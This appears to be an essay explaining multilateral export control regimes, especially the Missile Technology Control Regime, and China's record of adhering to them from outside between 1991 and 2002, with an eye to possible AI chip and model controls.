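# Following export control lists without joining the regimes: China's record and the prospects for AI controls

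## Export control regimes, their lists, and what it means to follow them from outside

Export control regimes are informal groups of states that agree on which sensitive goods their companies need a government licence to export. They are also called supplier regimes because their members are countries that make and export these goods. There are four, covering nuclear goods, chemical and biological goods, missiles, and conventional arms. None is based on a treaty. The members of each regime agree on a licensing policy and a control list, which is a technical catalogue of goods, software and technology. Each government then implements both through its own laws and licensing office.

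The lists are public, so a state can copy them without belonging to the group that wrote them, and many do. China is the most important case. Between 1997 and 2002, when it belonged to none of the four groups, it wrote regime lists into its own nuclear, chemical and missile regulations. It has since joined only one group. A similar situation could arise with advanced AI if the United States and its allies agreed on common controls for chips and models and a rival state had to decide whether to follow them.

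### The four regimes

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describes the regimes' guidelines and lists as the main reference points for the export controls of their members and of many non-members. Much of what the lists cover is dual-use, with both civilian and weapons uses, such as gyroscopes that can steer satellites or missiles.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) dates from 1975. Bauer and Bromley, in *The export control regimes*, trace it to India's first nuclear test a year earlier, which showed that a country could misuse nuclear technology it had received for peaceful purposes. NSG members control exports of nuclear material, nuclear equipment and related dual-use goods.

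The Australia Group began in 1985, after the use of chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq War. Its list covers chemicals, the equipment for producing them and, since a later extension, materials and equipment for biological weapons. Australia has always chaired the group.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, the youngest of the four regimes, started work in 1996. It covers conventional arms and related dual-use goods, and its members have discussed controls on semiconductors and quantum computers. Bauer's 2015 survey, *The export control regimes*, notes that it is also the only regime with a standing secretariat.

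The G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987. It now has 35 members, called Partners, including Russia and India. The founders were concerned with missiles for nuclear weapons, but in 1992 the members widened the aim to missiles for any weapon of mass destruction, including chemical and biological weapons. China's dealings with the MTCR were longer and more contested than its dealings with the other regimes, so this section describes the MTCR's rules in some detail.

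### How the missile regime works

The MTCR consists of two documents. The Guidelines are the licensing policy. The Annex is the control list, and it has two parts.

Category I holds the most sensitive items. According to the MTCR, these are complete rockets and unmanned aircraft able to carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km, together with their major subsystems, such as rocket stages, engines, guidance sets and re-entry vehicles. Classification depends on what the vehicle can do, so a space launcher or reconnaissance drone that meets the threshold counts just as a ballistic missile does. The Chinese M-11, which Washington and Beijing argued over through the 1990s, is close to the threshold. Category II holds less sensitive and dual-use components, plus complete systems that can reach 300 km with any payload. Under the MTCR Guidelines, a system that contains a Category I part also becomes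 Category I, unless the part cannot be separated, removed or copied.

For Category I exports the Guidelines set "a strong presumption to deny", whatever the purpose of the sale. A government may approve one only on rare occasions, and must first obtain binding assurances from the government of the receiving state. It must also take responsibility for ensuring that the item is used only for its stated purpose. The only outright ban is on exporting factories for making Category I items. Category II exports also need a licence, but the government weighs each case, considering the buyer's missile and space programmes, the likely end use and the risk that terrorists obtain the goods. If it concludes that the item is meant for delivering weapons of mass destruction, the strong presumption of denial applies again.

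A presumption is not a ban, because the Guidelines leave the decision to the "sole and sovereign judgement" of the exporting government. The group as a whole never votes on a licence.

Two further rules close gaps that a list alone would leave. The catch-all clause, which all members have had to adopt since 2003, requires a licence for an unlisted item when the authorities have told the exporter that the item may be intended for a missile that delivers weapons of mass destruction. An exporter who already knows of such a use must report it, and the authorities then decide whether the sale needs a licence. The no-undercut rule prevents a refused buyer from getting the same item from another member that doesn't know about the refusal. If Germany refuses to license a guidance component for a certain buyer and notifies the other members, Japan must consult Germany before it considers a sale by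 a Japanese firm to that buyer. Japan may still approve the sale afterwards.

The MTCR has no provisions for checking compliance, and members raise doubts about each other's conduct bilaterally. Its members have affirmed that membership gives a state no right to obtain technology from another member and no duty to supply it.

### Four ways to follow the rules without joining

The regime's rules have always been open to non-members. According to the same MTCR page, a country "can choose to adhere to the Guidelines without being obliged to join", and the Guidelines themselves end by welcoming the adherence of all states. But people use "adherence" for commitments of quite different strength, which accounts for a good part of the argument over China's record.

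The loosest commitment is a political pledge, a public statement about what a government intends to do. In November 2000, China announced that it had no intention of helping any country develop ballistic missiles able to deliver nuclear weapons, which it defined using the regime's figures of 500 kg and 300 km (Kan 2015, *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*). The pledge was narrower than Category I. It covered only ballistic missiles, whereas the Annex also covers cruise missiles and drones, and it was limited to nuclear delivery, although the regime's members had added chemical and biological weapons eight years earlier. China also promised export regulations at the time, but the pledge itself did not require exporters to apply for licences or give officials a way to refuse them.

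A state that promises to apply the Guidelines ties itself to a text that others wrote, which makes the promise easier to test if everyone agrees on which text it is. China promised in 1991 and 1992 to abide by the MTCR, but years later the American side was still unsure what the promise covered. Kan notes that it was unclear whether China accepted the 1993 revision of the Guidelines. In a 1996 fact sheet, the State Department said China controlled exports consistently with both the Guidelines and the Annex, but a Senate committee reported in 2000 that the department had told Congress China accepted the Guidelines but not the Annex. The difference matters because the Annex lists the goods to be controlled, so a state that accepts only the Guidelines has a policy on sensitive missile goods without having agreed which goods those are.

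Once a state writes the control list into its own law, the commitment binds exporters. A company must apply for a licence before it ships a listed item, and the authorities can charge it with an offence if it doesn't. China took this step for missiles in August 2002. But the law may copy the list and leave out the policy that goes with it, so that the government requires a licence for a rocket engine and then grants it every time. A copied list can also go out of date. The regimes' members normally adopt changes every year, prepared by technical experts, and a state outside has to amend its own law each time to keep up. States in the European Union can avoid this. Bauer observes that the EU's dual-use regulation makes the regimes' controls legally binding on every EU member, including those that don't belong to all the regimes.

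Since 2014, states outside the MTCR have also been able to notify it formally that they adhere to its rules. The members adopted the procedure at their Oslo meeting that year, and *Statement by the MTCR Chair* (Næss, 2015) describes it. The state writes to the French foreign ministry, which serves as the regime's Point of Contact in place of a secretariat. It declares full adherence to the Guidelines and a political commitment to control every item on the Annex, "including any subsequent changes". The declaration takes effect when the Point of Contact receives it, without a vote by the members. The members also stressed that adherence has no connection with membership. The MTCR currently lists Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia as adherents. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) lists China separately, as a state that has agreed to apply the Guidelines and whose application for membership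 is still under review.

On paper this is the most demanding of the four commitments, because the state binds itself in advance to changes that others will decide. It is also purely political, and in its original form a government could send the letter without having any export control law. In its *Public Statement from the Plenary Meeting of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (2017), the MTCR still asked states only for the political commitment. In a later version of the invitation, quoted in WorldECR's *Ringing the changes*, it also asks them to notify the regime that they have established controls consistent with the Annex and Guidelines. States don't all take on the four commitments in the same order. China, for example, has had a missile control list in law since 2002 but has never used the formal procedure.

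The Australia Group has copied the arrangement and, in 2015, added an inducement by promising its adherents access to "a broader range of information" from members. Bauer reports that, by the NSG's own count, 15 outside states had aligned their national rules with its guidelines and lists, but that its members were still discussing what benefits, if any, those states should get.

### What an outsider goes without, and what it keeps

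The most obvious thing a state loses by staying outside the regimes is a say over their lists. Members can propose changes, and because the regimes decide by consensus, any member can also block one. An outsider can do neither. According to SIPRI, Russia has used its seat in the MTCR, the NSG and the Wassenaar Arrangement to veto new list items. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* adds that a growing number of states have responded by adopting controls that Wassenaar members had proposed and discussed but could not agree on.

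China objected to this early on. At a hearing in June 1998, published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chinese Missile Proliferation* (1998), Joseph Biden, then the committee's senior Democrat, said China had declined to restrict dual-use exports on the grounds that it should not be bound by an agreement it had had no chance to shape. Biden found this strange, since by joining, China would gain the same right as everyone else to help write the list. His reply addresses future changes to the list, but it is a weaker answer to China's actual complaint, which was about the agreement's origins. It also assumes that the members, who also admit new members by consensus, would let China in.

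A state outside the regimes also does not receive denial notices, a less visible loss but perhaps a more practical one. The no-undercut rule works because members tell each other which buyers they have refused. Without those notices, an outside state may license a sale in good faith to a buyer that several members have just turned away, and those members would have trouble telling whether it had undercut them on purpose.

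The same is largely true of intelligence. MTCR members hold an Information Exchange Meeting and a separate meeting of licensing and enforcement officers alongside the yearly plenary, and staff from their Paris embassies meet regularly in between. They share information on how missile programmes buy what they need, and they cooperate to stop particular shipments. The MTCR has no observer category that would let outsiders attend. Bauer and Bromley write that NSG members can get specific data for the risk-management systems of their licensing and customs authorities.

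Non-members aren't entirely excluded from the MTCR's information sharing. Under the Guidelines, a government is to exchange relevant information, as necessary and appropriate, with "other governments applying the same Guidelines", which doesn't rule out non-members. The MTCR publishes the Guidelines, the Annex and an illustrated handbook to the Annex for anyone to use. It also briefs non-members on list changes, though not always quickly. In 2009 it invited them to a technical meeting to explain changes from the 2007 and 2008 plenaries, and fifteen countries attended.

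In exchange, the outsider remains free to interpret the rules. It decides whether a missile passes the 500 kg and 300 km threshold, what "rare occasions" means, and whether an old contract counts. Members also have much of this freedom, since each applies the rules at its own discretion. But a member has to abide by the group's consensus decisions and consult before approving an export that another member has refused, and it meets the other members several times a year.

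A state that adheres to the MTCR from outside also avoids the review that applicants for membership face. Before the members admit a state, they consider whether it has an effective export control system with a basis in law and whether it enforces the controls, and teams from four member countries visit the capital to discuss it. There is no regular inspection after admission, so this review is the closest thing the MTCR has to peer review. The 2014 procedure for adherence was designed without one, and a state's notice takes effect automatically on receipt.

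### "MTCR adherent" in American law

This would have had little legal force if the United States had not attached penalties to the Annex. In 1990 Congress required the President to sanction companies that trade in listed missile items, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear, Biological, Chemical, and Missile Proliferation Sanctions*. Section 2797b of title 22 of the U.S. Code, *Transfers of missile equipment or technology by foreign persons*, now applies to any foreign person who knowingly exports an Annex item that contributes to missile development in a country that is not an "MTCR adherent".

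The penalties depend on the item's category. An exporter of a Category II item loses US government contracts relating to missile technology, and licences to receive such technology, for two years. An exporter of a Category I item loses all US government contracts and all licences for goods on the US Munitions List for at least two years. If the President finds that the export contributed substantially to a missile programme, the United States also bans imports of the exporter's products. The President can waive the sanctions when national security requires it.

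Without an exception for countries that already ran the same controls, this law would have required the United States to punish a French company for a sale to a non-member that the French government had reviewed and licensed under the common Guidelines. Congress therefore made adherent status a legal category with two exemptions. As a rule, sanctions don't apply to an export that an adherent's own laws authorise, unless the exporter got the authorisation by fraud. They also don't apply to an export to an end user in an adherent country. The second exemption means that foreign companies can generally sell missile technology to an adherent without risking American sanctions, though adherence gives the state no right to buy it.

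Section 2797c, which appears next to the U.S. Code's *Authority relating to MTCR adherents*, defines an MTCR adherent as either a country that participates in the regime or one that, under an international understanding to which the United States is a party, "controls MTCR equipment or technology in accordance with the criteria and standards" of the regime. Neither a letter to the Point of Contact in Paris nor a unilateral pledge meets that definition on its own. A country outside the regime needs both an understanding with the United States and working controls. A state can therefore be an adherent in the regime's sense without being one under American law.

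China's first promise to follow the regime did not stop the United States from sanctioning Chinese firms again in 1993. Membership would have given them much more protection. At a 1998 Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing, Gary Milhollin, director of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, quoted a White House memorandum from that March which listed reasons for inviting China to join. One was that China could expect "substantial protection from future U.S. missile sanctions". Milhollin said the protection would be complete, because sanctions would not apply if a sale was legal under Chinese law, if China took action against the company, or if China found it innocent. He was nearly right about the statute as it then stood, except that sanctions could still apply to an unlicensed export that Beijing neither punished nor excused.

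Congress tightened the law in November 1999. An adherent's own enforcement now blocks sanctions only if the President certifies to Congress that the action was comprehensive and satisfied the United States, or that the United States accepts the grounds for a finding of innocence. Sanctions also now apply, despite the two exemptions, to an entity subordinate to a government that engages in certain exports described in another section of the code. An understanding concluded after 1 January 2000 counts only if the country either specifically agrees not to export Annex items that contribute to missiles in non-adherent countries, or accepts that the United States keeps the right to impose sanctions for such exports despite the country's status. If the United States brings a country into the category, the President must send Congress the text of the understanding, and the head of US intelligence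 must report any credible information that the country took part in sanctionable missile trade during the previous two years.

The 1999 amendment names no country and only partly meets Milhollin's main worry, so it may not have been a reply to the China debate, although the timing fits. Its narrower definition applies to outsiders with an understanding and not to members. A state that joined the MTCR would therefore still have the exemption for exports it had licensed, except where the new rule on entities subordinate to a government removed it. Another provision comes closer to singling China out. It covers countries with non-market economies, other than former members of the Warsaw Pact. Since 1991, the "person" liable to sanctions in these countries has included all government activities relating to missile development, and those affecting electronics, space systems and military aircraft.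 Few countries besides China fit that description and had missiles to sell. Congress did name China in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2000, where it opposed Chinese membership of the MTCR unless China met certain conditions and required a report on China's adherence to the regime (Congressional Research Service, 2002).

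## China's missile pledges before it published a list, 1991–2002

Between 1991 and 2000, China gave the United States three rounds of promises about its missile exports. Each time, the United States had sanctioned Chinese companies or was about to, and it lifted or waived the sanctions in return. The wording grew more precise with each round. But China did not publish a list of the missile goods it controlled until August 2002, and for much of the decade the two governments disagreed about what China had promised.

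### The first promise

The dispute began with the M-11, a road-mobile short-range ballistic missile. In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush declared sanctions on China for transferring M-11 technology to Pakistan. Kan's *China* (2003), a study of satellite exports, records that the sanctions took effect in June and named two companies. One was China Great Wall Industry Corporation, which sells launches on China's Long March rockets and had launched its first foreign satellite only the year before. The United States stopped licensing exports of missile technology, fast computers that can help with missile tests, and American satellites bound for Chinese launch sites.

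After Secretary of State James Baker visited Beijing in November 1991, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that China "intends to abide" by the MTCR. Baker was more definite, telling journalists that Chinese officials had said their promise would cover the M-11 and its sister missile, the M-9 (Wolfsthal 1994, *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation*). In February 1992 the foreign minister repeated the promise in a secret letter to Baker. Three weeks later the ministry said publicly that China would follow the "guidelines and parameters" of the existing regime once the United States had effectively lifted the sanctions. Bush waived them on 23 March.

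People outside the Chinese and US governments therefore knew of China's pledges only through a vague statement, a conditional one and Baker's paraphrase of a conversation. Wolfsthal, then an analyst at the Arms Control Association, acknowledged that Chinese officials might never have named the M-11 in their commitments, but he thought they clearly knew how the Americans understood those commitments.

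### Why a 280 km missile counts as a 300 km missile

China had an argument for leaving the M-11 out, because the missile reportedly flew 280 km with an 800 kg warhead and Category I begins at 300 km. The United States answered that a buyer could fit a lighter warhead. With a 500 kg warhead, the M-11 would fly more than 300 km and meet both the range and payload thresholds.

A rough calculation shows how this works. In the simplest model of a rocket, the final speed is proportional to ln(*m*₀/*m*₁), where *m*₀ is the mass at launch and *m*₁ is the mass left once the fuel has burned. Over short distances, the range grows roughly with the square of that speed. *Dong Feng 11*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives the missile's launch weight as 3,800 kg. Suppose this includes the 800 kg warhead, and that the empty missile weighs another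 700 kg. That leaves 2,300 kg of fuel, which stays the same whatever the warhead weighs.

| Warhead | Mass at launch | Mass after burnout | ln(*m*₀/*m*₁) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 kg | 3,800 kg | 1,500 kg | 0.93 | 280 km (reported) |
| 720 kg | 3,720 kg | 1,420 kg | 0.96 | about 300 km |
| 500 kg | 3,500 kg | 1,200 kg | 1.07 | about 370 km |

Taking 300 kg off the warhead raises the speed by 15 percent and the range by about a third. Taking off 80 kg is enough to reach 300 km. The weight of the empty missile is a guess, but it makes little difference. With the lighter warhead, the range would be about 380 km if the empty missile weighed 500 kg and about 360 km if it weighed 1,000 kg. The model also ignores air resistance and the pull of gravity during the burn, so it illustrates the trade-off between warhead weight and range but does not measure the real missile's performance.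 CSIS publishes a lower range of 280–300 km with a warhead of 500–800 kg. If the 300 km range is with the 500 kg warhead, the M-11 exactly meets the Category I threshold and therefore falls in that category.

The Soviet Scud-B probably explains why the missile came so close. According to Wolfsthal, the regime's founders took the 300 km range from the Scud-B, the most widely exported ballistic missile in history, and the 500 kg payload from intelligence estimates of the lightest warhead a new nuclear power could build. CSIS thinks China probably designed the M-11, from 1984 on, to compete with the Scud-B for export customers.

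### New sanctions and the 1994 joint statement

In September 1992 Bush decided to sell 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan. Two months later, according to a report that President Clinton sent to Congress in 1993, China may have delivered M-11 missiles or related equipment to Pakistan. In August 1993 the Clinton administration determined that China had shipped equipment but not whole missiles, and imposed Category II sanctions on 11 Chinese companies and agencies.

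The administration then began to weaken the sanctions. The State Department argued that they barred all satellite exports to China, the Commerce Department that they barred none. The satellite makers lobbied hard, and Norman Augustine, the chairman of Martin Marietta, wrote to Vice President Gore that the sanctions made American companies look like unreliable suppliers. In November 1993 Clinton accepted a compromise that let two satellites go ahead but not five others, and in January 1994 the administration exempted commercial communications satellites altogether. It had obtained nothing from China in exchange. Wolfsthal saw no change in Chinese behaviour afterwards.

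Anthony Lake, Clinton's national security adviser, had told the Chinese ambassador that lifting the remaining sanctions would require a more formal and binding promise than the one China made in 1991. Negotiations did not begin until September 1994. On 4 October, Secretary of State Warren Christopher and the Chinese foreign minister, Qian Qichen, signed a joint statement, which the State Department explained in a fact sheet, *Joint US-PRC Statement on Missile Proliferation* (1994). The United States would lift the 1993 sanctions, and China would then stop exporting ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying at least 500 kg over at least 300 km.

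The words "inherent capability" were the main gain over 1991. A missile meets the inherent capability test if it can produce enough energy to carry 500 kg over 300 km, whatever combination of range and payload the maker has advertised or demonstrated. Without the test, an exporter could take a missile out of the controls by quoting its range with a heavy warhead. The 280 km figure therefore no longer mattered. But Wolfsthal noticed that Qian and his aides never mentioned the M-11, the one missile in dispute, or admitted that it met the test. American officials worried in private that this would cause trouble later.

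China promised to ban exports of complete missiles, which was stricter than the regime's presumption of denial. The two American accounts differ on whether the ban also covered components, which the United States had sanctioned China for exporting in 1993. Christopher called the ban "global and verifiable" and said it covered missiles and their components, according to *US, China Sign Agreement on Missile Exports* (Scherr, 1994). The fact sheet from the same day describes a ban on missiles only and no method of verification. If the fact sheet is more accurate, China agreed to stop exporting complete missiles, which the United States had not yet formally found it to be doing, but offered only a general reaffirmation of the regime's "guidelines and parameters" on components.

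### Which rules had China accepted?

That phrase left room for argument about the version of the Guidelines and about whether China had accepted the Annex at all.

China's pledge appears to have covered the original 1987 Guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime. China promised to follow the existing regime in February 1992, and the members did not revise the Guidelines until the following year. In *Assessing Chinese Nonproliferation Policy*, testimony to a US commission on China, Yuan (2002) said that China had pledged to follow the 1987 text. The State Department's 1994 fact sheet supports this reading. After announcing that both countries had reaffirmed their commitments, the department named as its "next step" a Chinese commitment to control exports under the current Guidelines. The department is unlikely to have set that goal if it believed China had already agreed.

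Kan reports two conflicting State Department accounts, one from 1996 that included the Annex and a later one that did not, and does not choose between them.

In the 1994 text, the department recalled that it had urged China in 1993 to accept the "current MTCR guidelines and annex". But the agreement it announced was on guidelines and "parameters", its word for the figures of 300 km and 500 kg. In 1998 the United States was still offering China a reward for adopting the regime's controls on missile technology in full. Most likely, China had accepted the 1987 Guidelines and the two numbers but had left open which components it would control. The 1996 account may have rested on a private assurance or on wishful thinking.

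American officials also had a legal reason to be careful about saying that China had accepted the Annex. Doing so might have strengthened a Chinese claim to be an "MTCR adherent", a status that would exempt it from most missile sanctions. In its 1994 fact sheet, the department specified that sanctions would still apply to any future Chinese export of the kind that triggered the law.

Much of China's missile-related trade in the 1990s broke its pledge only if that pledge included the Annex. Yuan's list of reported Chinese exports to Iran in the middle of the decade includes guidance kits, gyroscopes and accelerometers. Accepting the Annex would have required China to license such goods and explain why it approved their export, but if it had accepted only a threshold for complete missiles, it could say that it had kept its word. *House Seeks to Limit Space Cooperation with China* (Diamond 1998)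 reports that American officials agreed China had sold no complete missiles or major subsystems since October 1994, although components had reportedly continued to flow to Iran and Pakistan. That pattern fits the narrow reading of the pledge well.

According to Kan (2002), *China's Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, US intelligence reportedly concluded in 1996 that China had given Pakistan blueprints and equipment for a missile factory. Analysts disagreed about whether the plant would make complete copies of the M-11 or only some major components. The Guidelines themselves ban the export of Category I factories, so China could not have relied on having accepted them without the Annex for this transfer.

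### Satellites and Taiwan

In 1997 and 1998 the United States and China discussed full Chinese membership of the MTCR. According to a White House memorandum of March 1998, which Milhollin quoted to the Senate, the United States offered to support China's membership and make satellite launches much easier if China adopted all the regime's controls on missile technology and ended missile cooperation with Iran.

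Each launch was worth between $40 million and $100 million, by Diamond's account. Congress had suspended satellite exports to China after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, so the President had to waive the suspension for each project. A bilateral agreement also capped the number of launches, at 11 new satellites to high orbit under the 1995 version. The memorandum proposed a blanket waiver for all future launches and a higher quota.

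The American officials John Holum and Robert Einhorn took the offer to Beijing in late March, and China turned it down. An American official told Diamond that China refused because the missile trade still had political value for it and because it had long objected to suppliers' cartels. China also complained that the United States sold ballistic missiles and long-range fighter-bombers to whomever it wished while asking China to give up similar sales. At the Clinton–Jiang summit in June, China again declined to join but said it was "actively studying" the matter.

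The offer might have been hard to keep even if China had accepted it, because Congress was turning against satellite exports to China. In April *The New York Times* reported that the Justice Department was investigating two satellite makers, Loral and Hughes, over advice they had allegedly given China after a rocket exploded. On 22 May the House of Representatives voted to ban commercial satellite exports to China. The ban didn't survive negotiations with the Senate, but Congress moved satellite licensing from the Commerce Department back to the stricter State Department from March 1999.

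Withholding licences was a weak threat from the start, because American manufacturers wanted Chinese launches as much as China wanted American satellites, and both would be hurt. Presidents kept granting Tiananmen waivers during missile disputes. Clinton signed one in July 1994, while China Great Wall was still under sanctions. Since the United States kept allowing launches anyway, China had little reason to give up its missile customers in return for them.

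China wanted the bargain to cover American arms sales to Taiwan, which it regarded as a breach of a 1982 communiqué in which the United States had said it intended to reduce them gradually. After the United States decided to sell F-16s to Taiwan, China walked out of talks among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council on conventional arms transfers. Chinese officials also refused to discuss their dealings with Pakistan unless the United States reversed the sale. Wolfsthal thought China might have sent M-11 equipment to Pakistan to press the United States to cancel the F-16 sale, and Kan lists retaliation as a possible motive. Yuan made the more general claim that China may deliberately leave its missile commitments unenforced to keep leverage over Taiwan and American missile defences.

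The timing supports this account of the 1992 delivery, but not of the trade as a whole. The United States had already sanctioned China over M-11 technology for Pakistan in 1991, more than a year before the F-16 decision. Yuan also gave other reasons for the trade, including Pakistan's value as a counterweight to India, the income it brought arms companies whose domestic orders were falling, and the central government's weak control over exporters. The Taiwan dispute seems more likely to have affected how much restraint China was willing to show at a given moment than to have created the trade.

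Wolfsthal proposed settling the two complaints in one deal. The United States would limit sales of advanced aircraft to the region, and China would stop exporting missiles, explicitly including the M-11. The MTCR looked one-sided to Beijing because it restricted the missiles China sold but not the manned aircraft China feared. But the proposal required the United States to admit that the F-16 sale had broken the 1982 communiqué, and the 1998 offer did not mention Taiwan.

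### Eight years to decide about the M-11

The United States also took a long time to settle what had happened in 1992. Gordon Oehler, a former head of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center, told the Senate in June 1998 that China had delivered 34 M-11s to Pakistan in November 1992. A month later, a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld also concluded that China had transferred complete missiles. In September 1999 the CIA publicly confirmed that Pakistan had M-11s from China. Five days later the State Department replied that it needed a "high standard of evidence" and had not yet decided that Category I sanctions were warranted. According to one press account, one reason for not acting was that the missiles were still in their crates at a Pakistani air base.

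The standard reflected economic concerns as well as evidence. Congress had just put satellites back on the US Munitions List, which Category I sanctions cover, so a formal finding that Pakistan had the missiles would have stopped the satellite trade unless the President waived the penalty. State Department spokesman Richard Boucher later listed the "economic consequences" of sanctions among the reasons for caution (Washington File, *Excerpts of Boucher Statement*, 2000). In testimony published as the Wisconsin Project's *US Satellite Exports and China* (1998), Milhollin directly linked the failure to sanction China to American satellite policy.

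On 21 November 2000, eight years after the reported delivery, the administration determined that Chinese entities had transferred Category I and Category II items to Pakistan, and Category II items to Iran. It waived the sanctions the same day.

### The pledge of November 2000 and the missing list

China had made a new promise in exchange for the waiver. China and the United States had broken off their arms control talks after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999 and, as Dingli Shen notes, resumed them only in July 2000. They reached a deal in early November, and Clinton and Jiang approved it at a summit in Brunei.

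The statement, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *China Missile Export & US Sanctions Announcements* (2000), went further than the earlier ones on procedure. China promised to publish a comprehensive list of missile-related goods, including dual-use items, and to require a licence for every item on it. Officials would consider the end use, the end user and the risk of diversion. They would give extra scrutiny to sales to countries developing nuclear-capable missiles, even if the goods were not on the list. This amounts to a limited catch-all. But China did not mention the MTCR, and said only that it would take the "relevant practices of other countries" into account.

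In return, the United States granted the waiver and agreed to discuss extending the launch agreement. It also resumed processing licence applications for satellite launches, which it had stopped doing in February, but did not promise to approve any particular licence.

Scoblic (2000), in *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*, asked the Chinese embassy why China would copy the regime's rules but not join. Its spokesman, Zhang Yuanyuan, saw no "rush" to join a regime drawn up without China. An American official suggested that China timed the pledge to acknowledge the administration's work to secure it permanent normal trade relations that autumn. Scoblic added that China may have hoped to prevent the passage of a Senate bill that would have made sanctions mandatory for certain weapons exports.

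China said it would enforce its "existing measures" until it published the list. The phrase implies that officials already had internal rules for missile exports, and perhaps an internal list that outsiders could not read. Boucher said the two governments had agreed in detail on "the items and the controls", so American negotiators may have known roughly what the list would contain. When a reporter asked about verification, Boucher could offer only continued consultations.

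A secret control list is hard for companies and customs officers to follow and hard for foreign governments to check. A Chinese company that makes high-strength steel cannot tell whether a sale needs a licence, and a customs officer without a copy of the list cannot stop the shipment. Foreign governments may see the shipment and still not know which rule it broke. If a Chinese firm sends accelerometers to a missile plant in Pakistan, they may not be on the list, the government may have approved the sale, or the firm may have evaded the controls. Each explanation calls for a different complaint, and without a public list China can answer a complaint based on one explanation by pointing to another.

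The pledge's wording added to the difficulty. Its phrase "in any way," read literally, covered even a single component. But China had said only that it had "no intention" of helping, so it could always reply that a company had acted on its own.

### The sanctions of September 2001

In March 2001 a reporter asked whether China had submitted any lists, according to the State Department's *U.S.-China Missile Agreement Implementation* (2001). In July Secretary of State Colin Powell, visiting Beijing, spoke of "outstanding issues" in China's fulfilment of the agreement. In early August *The Washington Times* reported that a Chinese company had made 12 shipments of components that year for Pakistan's Shaheen-1 and Shaheen-2 missiles. Experts from both sides met in Beijing on 23 August but did not settle the matter.

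On 1 September the State Department imposed two years of Category II sanctions on China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation for transferring missile technology to Pakistan, and on the Pakistani organisation that received it. The sanctions reached well beyond the one Chinese company they named, because missile sanctions in non-market economies also cover government activity in space systems and electronics. The United States stopped licensing satellites for launch or use by China's aerospace organisations, and this time President George W. Bush did not waive the sanctions. The launch agreement expired at the end of 2001 and was not replaced.

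In January 2002 a State Department official, Vann Van Diepen, said the transfers to Pakistan had been "inconsistent" with the November 2000 agreement. *China Issues Missile Export Controls* (Gordon 2002) reports that China had still not published the list by that August, despite repeated American requests. On 25 August, as Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage was arriving in Beijing, China published a control list along with the regulations, which Premier Zhu Rongji had signed three days earlier. The satellite ban remained in place after they were published.

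## China's nuclear and chemical regulations of 1995–1998

China began publishing export controls on chemicals and nuclear goods while it was still arguing with the United States about missiles. It issued a list of controlled chemicals in June 1996 and a list of nuclear goods in September 1997, five years before its missile list. Other governments had done most of the drafting. The nuclear lists followed those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which China had not yet joined. The chemical list came from a treaty, and in 1998 China added ten chemicals that the Australia Group controlled, although it had criticised the group for years.

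### Decrees and trading monopolies

Before the late 1970s China hardly needed an export control law. Xu (2019), in *China's evolving nuclear export control regime*, puts the country's foreign trade in 1978 at only $20.6 billion, less than 1 percent of the world total, and state companies with a legal monopoly handled all of it. The government could stop an export simply by instructing the company concerned. It also subsidised the nuclear and missile industries heavily, so they had little reason to look for foreign buyers.

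*Chasing the Dragon* (Medeiros, 2005), a RAND Corporation study that draws on interviews with Chinese and Western officials, calls these "administrative controls". They were internal decrees with no basis in published law. Officials had no clear standards for judging a buyer, and if they had control lists, they refused to show them to American diplomats. Each industry also supervised itself. The Ministry of Nuclear Industry decided in its yearly plan what its own trading firms would sell abroad. Its successor, the China National Nuclear Corporation, approved sales with a "ratification document" instead of a licence and only sometimes consulted other parts of the government, according to *Export Controls in the People's Republic of China 1998* (Cupitt and Murayama, 1999).

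A state trade monopoly can control exports strictly, as the Soviet one did, but only if exporters don't want to export and can't bypass it. Market reform removed both conditions. In the 1980s the government told the nuclear and aerospace industries to earn more of their own money, so the ministry that approved nuclear exports needed the hard currency they brought in. The right to trade abroad also spread, and by the early 1990s more than 2,500 companies had it. The government could see little of where exports ended up. In 1982 a Chinese shipment of heavy water, which some reactors need to run on natural uranium, went through a broker to India's nuclear weapons programme, even though China was India's main regional adversary.

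When China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1984, it promised to export nuclear goods only under safeguards, meaning the agency's inspections and accounting checks. Regulations in 1987 covered materials such as enriched uranium and plutonium, but not equipment. The Foreign Trade Law of 1994 provided a legal basis for broader controls. It allowed the government to restrict exports to protect national security or meet treaty obligations, and required it to draw up lists of restricted exports.

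### The ring magnets

In February 1996, *The Washington Times* reported that China had sold 5,000 ring magnets to the A.Q. Khan Research Laboratory at Kahuta, where Pakistan enriched uranium outside IAEA safeguards. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed in a cylinder. American intelligence experts believed the magnets were for the bearings that hold the top of the cylinder in place. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, China sold the magnets for about $70,000 and sent them in three shipments between December 1994 and mid-1995.

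Under American law, the ring magnet sale could bring penalties far greater than its price. At the end of February, Secretary of State Warren Christopher had the US Export-Import Bank suspend financing for business in China for a month. Boeing and the reactor maker Westinghouse told the White House that sanctions would hurt them. A Chinese vice foreign minister did not deny the sale and called it "peaceful nuclear cooperation". Chinese officials apparently also questioned whether ring magnets were controlled, since the international lists did not name them separately.

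They later said that China's leaders had not known of the sale. John Deutch, the CIA director, thought that officials at some level had probably approved it. On 10 May the State Department announced that it would not impose sanctions, because it had no evidence that the Chinese government had "willfully aided or abetted" Pakistan's weapons programme. The next day, China said that it would not assist nuclear facilities outside safeguards. It did not mention the magnets or sales to countries with suspected weapons programmes, although the United States had repeatedly asked for a broader public pledge.

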